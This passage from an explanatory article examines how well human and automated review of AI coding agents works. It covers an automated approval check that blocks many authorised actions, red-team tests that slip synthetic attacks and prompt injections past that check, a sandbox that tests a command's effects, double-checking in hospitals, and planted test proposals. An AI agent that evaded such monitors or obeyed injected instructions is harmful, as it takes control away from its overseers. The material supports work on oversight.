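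The 17% is based on 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any that nobody noticed. The 70.3% does not show how often auto mode fails in everyday work, where most requests are less ambiguous. Ji and colleagues also tested an early version of auto mode with one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used another model to judge the actions. A person who rechecked 50 of those judgements agreed with 44.

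On these hard cases, auto mode also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it examined. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% without any check, a small gain given how many authorised actions auto mode blocked.

### Outside tests and a check that watches effects

For two weeks, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo showed Anthropic some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic improved the check, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

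Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but that average includes attacks Anthropic had seen while improving the check. If the starting rate on the unseen attacks was also 12%, the other figures imply a final rate of nearly 8%. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies to deliberately hostile examples, not normal use. The test still shows that fixing known failures also helped against unseen attacks.

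Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested protection against prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that automated checks can stop such attacks. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with the automated check in OpenAI's Codex.

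Reading a command's text doesn't always reveal what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a system called Caper that runs each command in an isolated environment and records the effects. A language model compares those effects with the user's task, and Caper then keeps or undoes the changes. On 682 coding tasks that each contained a danger, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. In another 102 tasks, the danger was inside a tool that the command ran. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these with Caper and in at least 35.3% with the existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions of the same tasks.

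The method works only for effects that stay inside the isolated environment. Emails and payments cannot be undone once sent, so Caper runs commands without network access. Many privileged changes act on live systems and would be hard to rehearse this way.

In the file system designed by Zhong and colleagues, the agent works in a staging area, and a person, rather than a model, reviews the accumulated changes and decides whether they take effect. Changes to the files therefore still need human approval. The reviewer gets one request instead of many but has more to read at once.

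Replacing the reviewer with an automated check gives up the guarantee. That may be worthwhile for clearly dangerous commands, since auto mode caught 89% of them and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. But Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for people who already review every action carefully, and still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

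### A second human reviewer

Requiring a second person to approve a change preserves the guarantee that only humans can apply it. If two reviewers each caught 39% of silent defects, as the participants in the coding experiment did, and their errors were independent, together they would catch 63%. If the second reviewer always followed the first's decision, they would still catch only 39%.

Many hospitals have long used this measure, requiring two nurses to check certain medicines. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors. Only three of the studies were of good quality. One found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often staff followed the rule.

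A randomised trial suggests that the benefit of double-checking depends on the type of error. Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, had 43 pairs of nurses care for a simulated patient. When the researchers supplied the wrong vial, 54% of those assigned to single checks noticed, compared with 100% of those assigned to double checks. For a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight, the figures were 9% and 33%, a difference that could be chance with so few pairs. In some cases, the first nurse found an error and the second talked them out of acting on it.

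In everyday practice, the second check is seldom independent. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses double-checked more than nine in ten of these, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, such as the expected dose. Such checks were not associated with fewer errors than single checks.

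Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Nurses sometimes chose to double-check doses when the rules didn't require it, and those doses had fewer errors. The nurses may have taken more care when they had doubts, or more careful nurses may have asked for a second check more often. Either way, the result gives some support for letting reviewers call in a colleague when they are unsure, which takes much less time than requiring two approvals for everything.

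Code review has the same weakness if the second reviewer can see the first one's approval. Hiding the approval is easy but may not be enough. Two engineers who never speak to each other are still not independent if both learned about the outage from the same agent's explanation, so one of them would have to start from the logs instead.

### Making reviewers think first

"Cognitive forcing" measures interrupt quick acceptance and make a person reason before continuing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of these in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), where 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People followed wrong suggestions less often under these conditions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

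The designs that reduced this overreliance most also received the worst ratings from users. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, so the reviewers who most need the measure may benefit least.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The measures did especially poorly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

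*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test to the propose-then-apply pattern. An AI wrote a plan and a draft for each of several writing tasks, and 214 people judged whether the drafts were ready to use. Before reviewing a draft, one group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions, a second considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

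The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the task more mentally demanding. Asking both kinds of question was no better than asking about assumptions alone, and may have been worse. But participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so an organisation that chose its review form based on what reviewers liked could pick the less effective one.

For the failing checkout page, a useful question might be what else could have caused the timeouts, or what the agent assumed about the database's workload. The engineer could also write down a likely cause before opening the proposal. Either would add time to every review, and the second gives up part of the agent's advantage, because the engineer has to investigate without the agent's help.

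These experiments don't show whether the effect lasts through months of use. Answering a question that appears on every proposal could become as routine as the extra clicks in a browser warning. Asking it only for consequential changes, or varying it, might slow this habituation, as changing the appearance of warnings did for students in the app store study.

### Planting test proposals

Hsu and colleagues suggest directly measuring how many faults an organisation's own reviewers catch, which none of the remedies above does. From time to time, a bank would insert a proposal that is clearly wrong but harmless, record whether the reviewer stops it, and intercept it if the reviewer doesn't. The bank would also track how long reviewers take and how often they edit or refuse proposals.

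The results would affect how an agent is classified. Hsu and colleagues rate agents from T0 to T4, with higher levels meaning more autonomy. At T2, a person approves every important action. If the records show that people accept by reflex, the agent counts as T3, regardless of its settings. An agent that can only make suggestions, like one under the propose-then-apply pattern, is at T0, where a person carries out the work. The T0 label could be too reassuring, because that person might apply every draft unread, so their review needs testing just as much as review at T2.

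The proposal appears in a working draft and reports no trial. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands shows that the method is feasible, though.

Airports have used a similar method for years. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Besides measuring performance, this makes targets less rare, which should help people notice them. If 10 of 1,000 proposals are faulty, adding 40 faulty test proposals would raise the share of faulty ones from 1% to almost 5%. The measured catch rate would then apply to reviewers who see faults more often than usual, and it might fall if the tests stopped.

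Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007), in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, found that several methods failed to make people readier to report rare targets. Short practice sessions with many targets and full feedback did work, and people then kept up their better performance through long periods with few targets and no feedback. This favours occasional concentrated training over tests spread thinly over time. The feedback also has to be prompt, which is easy with a planted fault but often impossible with a real silent defect.

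A planted test measures only the kind of fault its designer thought of. A picture of a weapon tests whether a screener can read an X-ray, but not whether the rest of the checkpoint works. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screening in 67 of 70 tests, which covered searches of passengers as well as their bags. Reviewers who catch planted passwords in code may similarly miss a wrong assumption about how the system behaves. The experiments described earlier also suggest this, because adding extra targets helped people mainly with real targets that resembled the added ones.

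A reliable measurement also takes many tests. If a team stops 14 of 20 planted faults, its true catch rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. If it stops 70 of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 78%. But reviewing 100 test proposals at six minutes each takes ten hours, and measuring reviewers separately would take ten hours for each one.

Planted changes are harder to intercept under the propose-then-apply pattern than with permission prompts. With a prompt, the agent's software can block the planted command after the user approves it, but an engineer applying a proposed change may copy it and run it with their own credentials. The organisation therefore has to control the tool that applies changes, or test only with changes that would be harmless if applied.
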